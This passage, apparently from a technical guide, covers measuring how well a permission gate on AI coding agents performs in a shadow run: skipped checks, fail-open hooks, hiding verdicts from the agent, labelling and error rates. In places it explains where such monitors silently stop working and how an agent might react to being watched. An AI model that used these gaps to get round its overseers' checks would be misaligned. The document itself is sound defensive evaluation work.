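The harness also recorded skipped checks as passes. It skipped most runtime checks on any build it classified as unsafe to probe. Across four runs, this happened to 144 of 895 broken builds (16.1%) and 1 of 972 acceptable ones (0.1%). The rate for broken builds was between 15.6% and 16.6% in every run, including one with an entirely different set of checks.

This puts a ceiling on what any such check can detect. Let $s$ be the share of broken builds that the harness skips, and $r_{\text{run}}$ the check's recall on the builds where it runs. A skipped build can never count as detected, so the recall in practice is

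$$r = (1-s)\,r_{\text{run}} \le 1-s.$$

With $s = 0.161$, the ceiling is about 84%. A perfect check would appear to miss 16% of broken builds, and one that caught 90% of the broken builds it probed would catch about 76% of all broken builds. Improving the check's logic cannot raise the ceiling. This limit did not apply to the script-error check, which ran on every build because it watches the page load and does not need to probe the result.

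Xu's remedy is to record one of three values for each check: fired, ran without firing, or did not run. This separates a poor check from one the harness never started. The third value can also be informative, since almost every skipped build was broken. An alarm that fired on every skipped build would have separated the two groups about as well as engine-metadata did.

The 84% applies only to that harness. Xu sampled one deployment over a short window, the four runs may share some builds, and the labels depend partly on the vision model. The mechanism could easily recur in an action gate, though. A very long script might exceed the gate's input or time limit, and long scripts may well be harmful more often than short ones. AWS counts incomplete evaluations separately, which gives a team at least a rough version of the third value.

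Each record should also include the reason for the verdict. In Xu's system, 32.5% of the vision model's rejections listed no issue, so anyone investigating them had nothing to start from.

### Timeouts and failure defaults

When a gate crashes or times out, the harness either lets the action go ahead (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). Several widely used systems fail open by default. In Claude Code, the call normally continues when a custom hook times out or crashes, unless the hook's owner has set `onFailure` to "block". A mistyped path has the same effect, because the hook never starts. Microsoft's and Cursor's hooks also fail open unless the owner chooses otherwise, and Microsoft warns that a crash then silently removes the guardrail.

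If auto mode's own classifier returns no readable verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and, according to OpenAI, tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

A team can estimate the effect of either choice from its shadow log. Suppose the gate returns no verdict on a share $u_h$ of harmful actions and a share $u_b$ of benign ones, and has recall $r$ and FPR $f$ on the rest.

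| | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | $(1-u_h)\,r$ | $(1-u_b)\,f$ |
| Fail closed | $u_h + (1-u_h)\,r$ | $u_b + (1-u_b)\,f$ |

A gate might have 80% recall and a 1.2% FPR when it runs, but return no verdict on 16% of harmful actions and 1% of benign ones. Failing open, which allows the actions without a verdict, gives a recall of about 67% and an FPR of about 1.2%. Failing closed, which blocks them, raises recall to about 83% but nearly doubles the FPR to 2.2%. If the missing verdicts fall mostly on benign actions, as they would during a network outage, failing closed adds little safety and stops a lot of work. The team could also fail closed only for irreversible actions.

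During the shadow run, the gate always fails open, and the record shows what enforcement would have done. The run cannot show whether the blocking mechanism works. For example, a Claude Code hook blocks an action when it exits with code 2, but code 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, normally lets the action through. A script that uses code 1 to block could produce a perfect shadow log and then block nothing under enforcement. Before enforcement, the team should trigger a real block on a harmless command in a test project, then break the hook on purpose to check whether actions are blocked or allowed when it fails.

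### Keeping verdicts from the agent and its users

An agent that knows about the gate's verdicts may change its behaviour, and the run would then no longer measure ordinary work. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) sets a useful standard. In its experiment on six models, the system prompt, tool descriptions and tool responses were the same in observe mode as in the runs without monitoring.

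A shadow run can leak in ordinary ways. Microsoft's example of an audit hook adds the line "[AUDIT] This tool call was recorded." to the conversation as a user message, so the agent reads it after each call. Claude Code shows users a notice when a hook fails. A log on the developer's machine can also leak, because an agent running under the developer's account can usually open any file the developer can. Sending records promptly to a separate server and keeping the log folder out of the agent's reach prevents most of this access.

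The gate's decisions can also leak through users. A developer who learns that the gate would have blocked a command may phrase the next request more carefully. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* deliberately shows users their consumption during its shadow phase. That makes sense for spending limits, because the company wants people to adjust, but similar feedback would distort an estimate of how often a gate interrupts normal work.

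### Privacy of the log

The log records in detail how individual people work. Elastic limited its log to metadata such as command lines, file paths and tool names, leaving out file contents, prompts and model responses. Only the small team that runs the system had access. Before the rollout, Elastic published an internal page explaining what it collected, why, and who could query it, and nobody objected to the basic idea. A team can announce its logging and still keep the individual verdicts hidden.

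However, Elastic's rule is too strict for testing many gates. If the gate judges an action by what the user asked for, reviewers need the user's messages, which can contain confidential plans or personal details. Even command lines sometimes include passwords or access tokens. The team therefore has to hold more sensitive data than Elastic did and should protect it accordingly.

The team can leave the full context on the user's machine and collect only the sessions that reviewers will label. Prempti's alerts and logs stay on the machine unless the user forwards them, according to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, and Codex keeps its review transcripts in a local folder by default. The team can narrow the collection further by including only users who consent. When Anthropic re-graded flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, it used only accounts that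 had opted in to having their data used for training and analysis. But people who opt in may do different work from those who don't, so the team should compare the two groups' tools and tasks before applying the results to everyone.

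## Deciding which actions should have been blocked

A shadow log records the gate's verdict on each action but not whether the verdict was right. The false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR) come from comparing those verdicts with the reference labels and counting every disagreement as the gate's mistake. Wrong labels can therefore make the gate look better or worse than it is.

Medical researchers also face this problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that judged chest CT scans for COVID-19 against a laboratory test that can miss early infections. The scans appeared to have a false positive rate of 75%, but some of those false positives may have been real infections. When the reference is imperfect, *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* prefers the terms "positive agreement" and "negative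 agreement" to "sensitivity" and "specificity", because the latter imply that the true answer is known.

### Where labels can come from

The easiest label to collect is the user's answer to a permission prompt. An approval is weak evidence that an action was benign, since many users approve nearly everything. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and 143 refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, so its false negative rate was 11%. If the testers' answers had been used as labels, only the 143 refused commands would have counted as harmful. Auto mode missed six of those, so its false negative rate would have been measured as 4%. The 800 commands that it correctly blocked but testers had approved would have counted as false positives.

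Auto-review's usability figure has the same weakness. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but the users may have been wrong to approve some of the other 0.9%. Refusals can mislead too, because a user may turn down a harmless command after a change of plan.

Later incidents and reversals are better evidence of harm, when they exist. Anthropic collected 52 real harmful actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A set like this leaves out harm that nobody noticed, and a gate may well miss the same subtle cases, so its measured FNR would be too low. Reversals also create false labels, since developers undo many legitimate changes. Every action needs the same follow-up period before the lack of a reported problem counts as evidence that it was benign. Pavlou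 and colleagues report that in studies of MRI for early multiple sclerosis, shorter follow-up tended to inflate estimates of both the scans' recall and their FPR.

Experts can judge actions that drew no complaint, but they wrongly approve some and wrongly reject others, often because they don't know what the user meant. They may also disagree with the policy about how serious a harm must be to justify blocking. In tests with planted malicious instructions, Auto-review's recall was 99.3% on three kinds of attack but 90.2% once the set included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review let the added cases through mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Many of the recorded misses may therefore be labeling errors.

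A grading model, a language model that labels actions by written instructions, can cover the whole log. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people agreed on whether an agent had behaved safely in 128 of 160 sessions, and a GPT-5.4 grader matched them on 109 of those 128. These agreement rates don't show which harms a grader misses. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a language model grading its conversations. The automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

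In a set of 220 conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about mishandled carts or order confirmations, but its form had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the notes under brand voice, and the automatic check did not use the scores. A grader for an action gate likewise needs a field for whether the action was authorised. When Anthropic re-graded flagged sessions, it used one scale for the severity of the harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

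It makes sense for most teams to have experts label a random sample of the actions the model grades, including ones it calls benign. Comparing the experts' labels with the model's grades gives the model's error rates, which are needed for any later correction.

### The rule, and one case worked through

The written rule should require reviewers to answer the same questions about every action. Did the user authorise this action on these targets? Can someone undo it, and how hard would that be? Does it affect anything beyond the user's own work? A simple policy might block any unauthorised action that is hard to undo or that affects other people.

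The hardest part is judging whether the user authorised the action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Human reviewers can make the same mistake, so the rule should settle the common cases in advance. Under auto mode's instructions, for example, "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order, and anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

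*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode and listed, for each task, the targets that matched the ticket, owner and environment in the user's request. The agent had to leave everything else alone, so deciding which actions should have been blocked was nearly mechanical. Live work doesn't come with such a list, but a reviewer can write one from the user's messages before looking at what the agent did.

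For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent might list the branches on the shared server, pick 14 whose names match a pattern, and delete them.

- **Authorisation:** The user asked for a deletion but didn't say whether to include the server, whose branches to delete, or how old "old" was. The user may have meant only local branches. The agent chose the 14 targets itself, so they were unauthorised.
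- **Reversibility:** Someone can restore a deleted branch if a copy of its last commit survives. The agent didn't check for copies, so the reviewer should treat the deletion as irreversible.
- **Reach:** Colleagues use the same server, and some of the branches may hold their only copy of unfinished work.

The label is "harmful" even if all 14 branches turn out to be abandoned, because the policy is about what the agent should do with the information it has. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, also labels a session unsafe if the agent relied on an unverified assumption.

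Small changes to the conversation can change whether the action should have been blocked. If the user had written "delete my merged branches on the server" and the agent had deleted exactly those, the action would be benign. If the agent had shown the user all 14 names and the user had replied "yes, the old ones", the case would be unclear, because a reviewer could reasonably read that as consent to the whole list or to part of it.

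The rule must also cover whether to block an agent for how it makes a permitted change. Ji and colleagues had a person check 50 labels, and three of the six disagreements were about agents that edited a file directly to change a target they were allowed to change. Reviewers should also label actions by their actual effects, including those the gate couldn't detect. If `make clean` would delete the source code, it should be labeled harmful, even though the gate received only those two harmless-looking words. Otherwise the FNR will leave out harmful actions that the gate allowed because it couldn't detect their effects.

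### Hidden verdicts, two labels and unclear cases

Reviewers should not see the gate's verdict because it could anchor their labels, as the system's suggestions seem to have done in Gallifant and colleagues' study. Pavlou and colleagues call this diagnostic review bias. In one protocol for an eye-disease model, *Development and evaluation of multimodal AI for diagnosis and triage*, the people who set the reference label see the patient's clinical information but not the model's output.

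Professional experience does little to protect people from being swayed by an agent. In a randomised trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with a coding agent on a realistic statistical analysis. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Labelling actions is a different task, but it also requires judgement where more than one answer can seem reasonable.

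Reviewers who receive only flagged actions can guess the gate's verdict even if it is hidden from the screen, so the queue should mix flagged actions with a sample of allowed ones.

Two reviewers should label each action independently, and a third should settle disagreements. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) used this arrangement for agents that operate phones, and its two experts agreed on 85% of the 40 borderline outputs. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), all three reviewers agreed on the safety of 70 of 84 actions. Reviewers seem to agree more often when the question is narrow. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), they gave the same score for the risk of an agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time, but for the agent's helpfulness only 49.6% of the time.

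Raw agreement is flattering when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers label 2,000 actions and each calls 20 of them harmful, with 12 in common. They agree on 99.2% of the actions, but on only 12 of the 28 that either of them called harmful. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if both reviewers had handed out their labels at random. Here $p_e$ is 98.0%, so kappa is only about 0.6 (perfect agreement gives 1). The team should report kappa alongside the 12 of 28.

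Some actions will remain unclear after discussion because the record is missing information or the rule doesn't cover the case. These need their own "unclear" label, separate from "the agent should have asked first", which is a definite answer. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) has a separate "ask" label for acceptable actions whose intent or target the user left open, and a team whose gate can escalate may want one too.

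Benchmark builders can drop unclear cases, as *AURA-Eval* did with eight of 251 samples. In a shadow run, dropping them can make the gate look better than it is. Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 actions. They judge 17 harmful, and the gate would block 14 of them. They judge 1,973 benign, and the gate would block 20 of them. They can't decide on the other ten, and the gate would block six of them.

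| Ten unclear actions | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 17.6% (3 of 17) | 1.01% (20 of 1,973) |
| All counted as harmful | 25.9% (7 of 27) | 1.01% (20 of 1,973) |
| All counted as benign | 17.6% (3 of 17) | 1.31% (26 of 1,983) |
| All counted against the gate | 33.3% (7 of 21) | 1.31% (26 of 1,979) |

Leaving them out combines the lower FNR with the lower FPR. A report should give at least the two middle rows. In the last row, the six blocks count as false positives and the four allowed actions count as misses. This adapts a cautious rule that Pavlou and colleagues recommend for inconclusive test results.

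### When the gate helps to make its own labels

If the test being evaluated contributes to the reference label, its accuracy will look too high. Pavlou and colleagues call this incorporation bias. It is one reason the Toronto team hid its kidney model's predictions from surgeons.

The grader's mistakes overlap with the gate's when the team uses the gate's explanations as draft labels, or when the grading model belongs to the same family as the gate and shares its weaknesses. Suppose a run contains 100 harmful actions, of which the gate catches 80 and the grader fails to recognise 15. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the gate's, the grader will label 85 actions harmful, the gate will have caught about 68 of those, and measured recall will still be about 80%. If all 15 are among the 20 the gate missed, the gate will have caught 80 of the 85, and measured recall will rise to 94%.

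Ji and colleagues used Claude Opus to label actions judged by a Claude gate. They reduced the risk of favouritism by giving Opus the list of authorised targets, so it mostly had to compare names. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested for favouritism directly. Its grader came from the same company as one of the four models it graded, and the grader's net error was almost the same for that model as for the other three. However, the human labellers saw the grader's verdict on the labelling form, which makes their labels a weaker check on it.

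If the team wants to compare human approvers with the gate, it needs to score them with the same care. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* scored each reader against the answer the other two agreed on, so that no reader was scored against their own answer.

Rechecking only the actions on which the gate and the reviewers disagree introduces a less obvious form of the bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, advises against this. On a second look, reviewers may change their minds and agree with the gate, but they never recheck the actions that both they and the gate got wrong, so the gate's score can only rise.

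### How a small labelling error swamps a low rate

Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions (0.1%) are harmful. If reviewers recognise all 100 but wrongly label 1% of the 99,900 benign actions harmful, they will produce 1,099 "harmful" labels, of which 999 (91%) are errors.

Suppose a gate has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1.2%. It blocks 80 of the 100 truly harmful actions and, if its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', about 12 of the 999 harmless actions mislabelled as harmful. Its measured recall is 92 of 1,099, or 8%. Its measured FPR is still 1.2%, because removing 999 actions from nearly 100,000 barely affects it. Labels that are accurate enough to estimate the FPR can therefore be useless for estimating the FNR.

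Having a second reviewer label actions independently helps a great deal. If two reviewers each mislabelled 1% of actions at random, they would both mislabel only about ten benign actions. Real reviewers tend to mislabel the same confusing cases, so the improvement will be smaller. Telling the second reviewer to look for reasons a label is wrong also helps. When Zhang and colleagues did this, only 85 of 147 suspected problems remained. The second review has to cover every action labelled harmful, whether or not the gate would have blocked it.

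### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the team knows how often its reviewers err, it can correct the prevalence they report. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978. Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmful actions that reviewers label harmful and $\beta$ the share of benign actions that they label benign. Both describe the reviewers, not the gate. If the true prevalence is $\rho$, the share of actions labelled harmful will be

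$$\rho^* = \alpha\rho + (1-\beta)(1-\rho),$$

and solving for $\rho$ gives the correction:

$$\rho = \frac{\rho^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}.$$

In the example, $\rho^*$ is 1.099%, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.99, and the formula returns the true rate of 0.1%. To correct the gate's FNR, the team can apply the formula separately to the actions the gate blocked and the ones it allowed. But reviewers would have labelled 1,007 of the allowed actions as harmful, and the correction has to subtract 987 from that count to get the 20 real misses.

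That leaves almost no room for error in $\beta$. If the team estimated it at 0.992 instead of 0.99, the corrected prevalence would triple to 0.3%. At 0.988, it would be below zero. Checking the reviewers on 1,000 actions known to be benign would give $\beta$ a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is three times the prevalence. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 40,000 such actions.

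The HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example has the same difficulty. Of 225 pregnant participants, 5.3% tested positive, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Most of the uncertainty arose because $\beta$ was estimated from 32 people.

Impossible corrected rates are common when there is little validation data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because $\beta$ was estimated from three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative results to zero, but for a gate, such a zero would mean only that the harm rate can't be distinguished from reviewer error using those labels. If the labeller reports no harm at all, as with the automatic check on the ordering agent, the formula can't estimate the harm rate. A confidence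 interval should include the uncertainty in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as well as in the main sample, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval for models used as graders.

The correction also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same wherever the team applies them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they differ. The correction divides by $\alpha + \beta - 1$, which measures how much better than chance the labeller is. For one labeller grading answers to biology questions, this was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one model's error rates for both can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. A team runs the same risk if it measures its labeller's error rates on one agent and reuses them after an upgrade.

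Fiedler found that an alternative called PPI++ was more stable. It starts with the rate in a human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by the difference between the grader's rate on new data and its rate on that sample. This requires a new set of human labels for each agent.

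## Estimating how often the gate would block benign actions

A few hundred labels are often enough to estimate the gate's false-positive rate from a shadow log. Predicting how that rate will affect users is harder, because the effect depends on which actions the team counts and whether blocks of benign actions are spread out or clustered.

### From the log to a rate

To estimate the false positive rate (FPR), the team labels the actions that the gate would have blocked and divides the number of benign ones by the number of benign actions that the gate examined. Suppose the gate examined 100,000 actions and would have blocked 1,000, of which reviewers label 750 benign and 250 harmful. Some of the 99,000 allowed actions may also have been harmful, but this hardly affects the result. The FPR is 750 of 99,750 if none were harmful and 750 of 99,500 if 250 were, and both round to 0.75%. The team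 therefore doesn't need labels for the allowed actions to estimate the FPR. It gives reviewers some allowed actions only so that they can't tell which actions the gate would have blocked.

If 1,000 would-be blocks are too many to label, reviewers can label a random sample. If they label 200 and find 150 benign, the estimate is still 0.75%, with a 95% range of about 0.69% to 0.80% from sampling error in the labels alone. The sample has to be random because the latest 200 blocks, for example, might all come from one unusual afternoon.

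Actions that the gate blocks without classifying them need a separate count. According to Anthropic, when auto mode's classifier returns no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action but leaves it out of the "Recently denied" list. A team that used only that list for its count would miss those interruptions.

### Anthropic's 0.4% and its margin of error

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of benign calls, and the full pipeline 0.4%. Anthropic doesn't say how it labelled the calls, or whether they included the file reads and project edits that normally skip the classifier. If it assumed that all 10,000 were benign, it would have counted any correct blocks as errors, and the true false positive rate would be somewhat lower. The test used an older classifier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the August 2026 announcement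 that made auto mode the default gave no newer figure.

An FPR of 0.4% corresponds to about 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 calls, few enough for chance to matter. The Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent actions, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

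with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 40 in 10,000, it runs from 0.29% to 0.54%.

Many people learn a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that its coverage is erratic even where textbooks call it safe, and they recommend the Wilson interval among others for small samples. The Wald interval fails most obviously when a test finds no errors, because it then runs from zero to zero. When there are no errors in $n$ samples, the Wilson upper limit is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) calculates as 0.038% for 10,000 samples.

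*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) emphasises that a margin of error should be judged against the size of the rate. Anthropic's 8.5% is accurate to within about 6% of its value, but the 0.4% only to within about a third of its value. Estimating the 0.4% to within a tenth of its value would take roughly 96,000 independent actions. Such accuracy can be worth having in a large deployment. In an example in *ConformalGuard* (2026), an email filter with a false positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate messages a day to analysts, and at 1.5% it sends 750.

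### Which actions to count

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that reached the reviewer and 99.93% of all actions. The rates differ because most actions never reach the reviewer. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the 7 denials are 0.97% of the 720 reviewed actions but only 0.07% of the total. Some of those denials may have been correct, so the false positive rate could be lower than the denial rate, whichever total is used.

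These figures aren't fairly comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because many routine shell commands that would go to Claude Code's classifier never reach Codex's reviewer, and the requests that do are probably harder to judge. Auto-review seems to interfere about twice as often as auto mode per reviewed action, but about one-sixth as often per action overall.

The rate of wrong denials per reviewed action can rise even when the user's experience improves. OpenAI advises teams with too many routine reviews to add narrow exceptions for folders and commands they use often. Suppose all 7 denials among the snapshot's 720 requests were wrong, and a team adds exceptions that cover 400 of those requests, including one of the 7. The reviewer now wrongly denies 6 of the remaining 320 requests, so the rate rises from 1.0% to 1.9% although users meet one fewer wrong block.

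A report needs both the rate per examined action, which shows how well the gate judges actions, and the rate per action overall, which shows how much the gate would disrupt work.

### From actions to sessions

If wrong blocks are independent, the chance of meeting at least one in a session with $n$ examined benign actions is

$$1 - (1-\text{FPR})^n.$$

If the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of such actions, a session with 200 of them has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. The Wilson limits on the 0.4% rate give a range of 44% to 66% for that chance. Anthropic reports that the agent usually only has to retry after a wrong block.

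*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a similar-looking figure, but it is a rate per conversation. Its classifiers, which screen chatbot conversations for dangerous content, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about one extra refusal per 260 conversations.

Companies that already use a gate often report the share of sessions with a block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included an auto mode denial at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct denials from wrong ones. It also can't be converted to an FPR without the session lengths, which Vorwerck doesn't give. Independent errors at a rate of 0.4% would produce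 a 10% share in sessions of only 26 examined actions, but longer sessions could produce the same share if the errors were less frequent or came in clusters.

### Why wrong blocks cluster

Wrong blocks are rarely independent. Auto mode's classifier initially treats only the working directory and the current repository's configured remote servers as trusted. Until someone adds a company's other code hosts and storage to the trusted list, the classifier may block every push or upload to them. Anthropic lists pushes to a user's own repositories among the most common false positives, and says that repeated denials for one destination usually mean the classifier lacks context. A single missing setting can cause errors for everyone who uses that destination, especially people whose task is to publish there. Fixed rules can repeat their mistakes just as reliably. The star-rating error that Wu found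 on the first day of shadow mode would have recurred every day under enforcement.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations to predict whether its next output will leak a secret. The detector's threshold was set to flag 5% of benign calls. Episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one. The detector flagged 59%. Raghav attributes the gap to false flags clustering in the same episodes, though variation in episode length may explain part of it.

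When wrongful blocks cluster, they interrupt fewer sessions but disrupt some of them badly. Suppose a shadow log holds 100 sessions of 100 benign actions each, with 40 would-be blocks in total. If the errors were independent, about 33% of sessions would contain at least one. If eight sessions contained five each, only 8% would be affected, but those sessions could easily reach auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row. In an unattended run, Claude Code then ends the process because there is no user to take over.

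The FPR also becomes less certain, because eight bad sessions carry much less information than 40 unrelated errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error for grouped data:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}.$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the gate would block action $i$ in session $c$ and 0 otherwise, $\bar{s}$ is the overall rate, and $SE$ is the ordinary standard error. The added term grows when errors cluster in the same sessions. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

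Resampling whole sessions gets at the same uncertainty without a formula:

1. Draw 100 sessions at random from the 100 in the log, putting each back after drawing it, and keep all of its actions.
2. Calculate the FPR on the drawn sessions.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the example with eight bad sessions, the range is about 0.15% to 0.70%, more than twice as wide as the Wilson interval for the same 40 errors. If a few people or repositories account for most sessions, the team should resample people or repositories, since sessions from the same source share causes of error. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of items, which here means 100 sessions next to 10,000 actions.

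### What share of blocks would be right

When harmful actions are rare, most of a gate's blocks could be wrong even if its FPR is as low as auto mode's. Suppose one in 1,000 examined actions is harmful, and the gate has auto mode's FPR of 0.4% and the false-negative rate of 17% that Anthropic measured on 52 real cases. Out of 100,000 actions, the gate would block 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 of the 99,900 benign ones. Its precision would be about 17%, with nearly five wrong blocks for every correct one.

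| Harmful actions | Precision, first stage only | Precision, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

At one harmful action in 1,000, the first stage alone would make about 90 wrong blocks for every right one.

These prevalences are assumptions. A team can't tell from Anthropic's figures which row applies to it, but it can calculate its precision from its own labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which studies detectors of failed agent runs, recommends choosing the threshold by how many alerts staff can handle. Its best detector had a 10% FPR and 63% recall, so its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did.

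Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets in eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving agents. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one.

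### Rates from curated benign sets

A test set's benign cases matter as much as its harmful ones. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested a firewall of the same name, which checks agents' tool calls against text patterns and written policies. It produced 6 false positives on 500 benign calls from "production-like workflows", a rate of 1.2%. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.55% to 2.6%, but it accounts only for sampling error within those workflows.

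In all six errors, the gate flagged a legitimate database query containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common trick for breaking into databases. An agent that never queries a database would not trigger this error, while one that writes reports from customer records might trigger it often. The 1.2% rate therefore depends mostly on how many such queries the test included.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a gate would block benign actions. With its default settings, the gate in *Parallax* (2026) blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. With its strictest settings, it blocked 18. Fourteen of those were file writes, file deletions, emails and web requests, which a classifier trained on the text of malicious prompts misclassified as attacks. A language model blocked the other four. *Parallax* attributes those blocks to random variation between runs, since the settings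 didn't change how the model judged those commands. A repeat of the default run might therefore block some of them too. Even without that variation, blocking 0 of 50 actions is consistent with a true rate as high as 7%, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval.

Abbasi and colleagues measured how the mix of benign sessions affects the false-positive rate. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary benign sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's action serves the user's goal. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of benign sessions on one benchmark and 31% on another that included hard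 negatives, so a supplier could honestly quote either figure.

### Breaking the rate down by action type and customer

A single overall rate can hide a serious problem with one kind of work. In this invented shadow log, the overall FPR is the same 0.4% as Anthropic's:

| Action type | Benign actions examined | Wrong blocks | FPR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% | 0.05–0.21% |
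| Web fetches | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.08–0.51% |
| Pushes and uploads | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 3.4–7.3% |
| Other external tools | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.31–2.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.29–0.54% |

Pushes and uploads make up 5% of the actions but well over half of the wrong blocks. The intervals assume that errors are independent, so the team should check whether most of the 25 errors came from one session or repository. Auto mode labels each denial with the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", so sorting the errors by rule can narrow the cause further.

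These rates also help to predict the FPR for a customer, or for another department, with a different mix of work. If a share $w_k$ of its benign actions is of type $k$, and the gate's FPR on that type is $f_k$, its expected FPR is

$$\sum_k w_k f_k.$$

A customer whose agents' actions are half pushes and uploads and half shell commands should expect a block rate of about 2.6% on benign actions, more than six times the average. If its measured rate is much higher than that, the likely cause is something in its own setup, such as a code host missing from the trusted list.

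Customers may also change what the gate is supposed to block. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use fixed rules to deny the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and some teams there made the classifier stricter or looser for their own work. Reviewers need each customer's policy when they label that customer's actions, because blocking a routine email would be correct under that manager's settings but a false positive under someone else's.

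Small customers will rarely have enough data for a useful FPR estimate of their own. A customer with 300 examined benign actions and no wrong blocks could still have an FPR as high as 1.3%, so it makes sense to pool its data with that of customers that do similar work under the same settings.

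## Estimating how many harmful actions the gate would miss

Reviewers can find a gate's false positives in a shadow log by checking the actions it flagged. Its misses are harder to find because they are among the actions it allowed, which are far more numerous and which nobody normally reviews. To estimate the false-negative rate (FNR), a team has to label a random sample of allowed actions. Harmful actions are so rare that the team will usually need constructed test cases as well.

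### Verification bias

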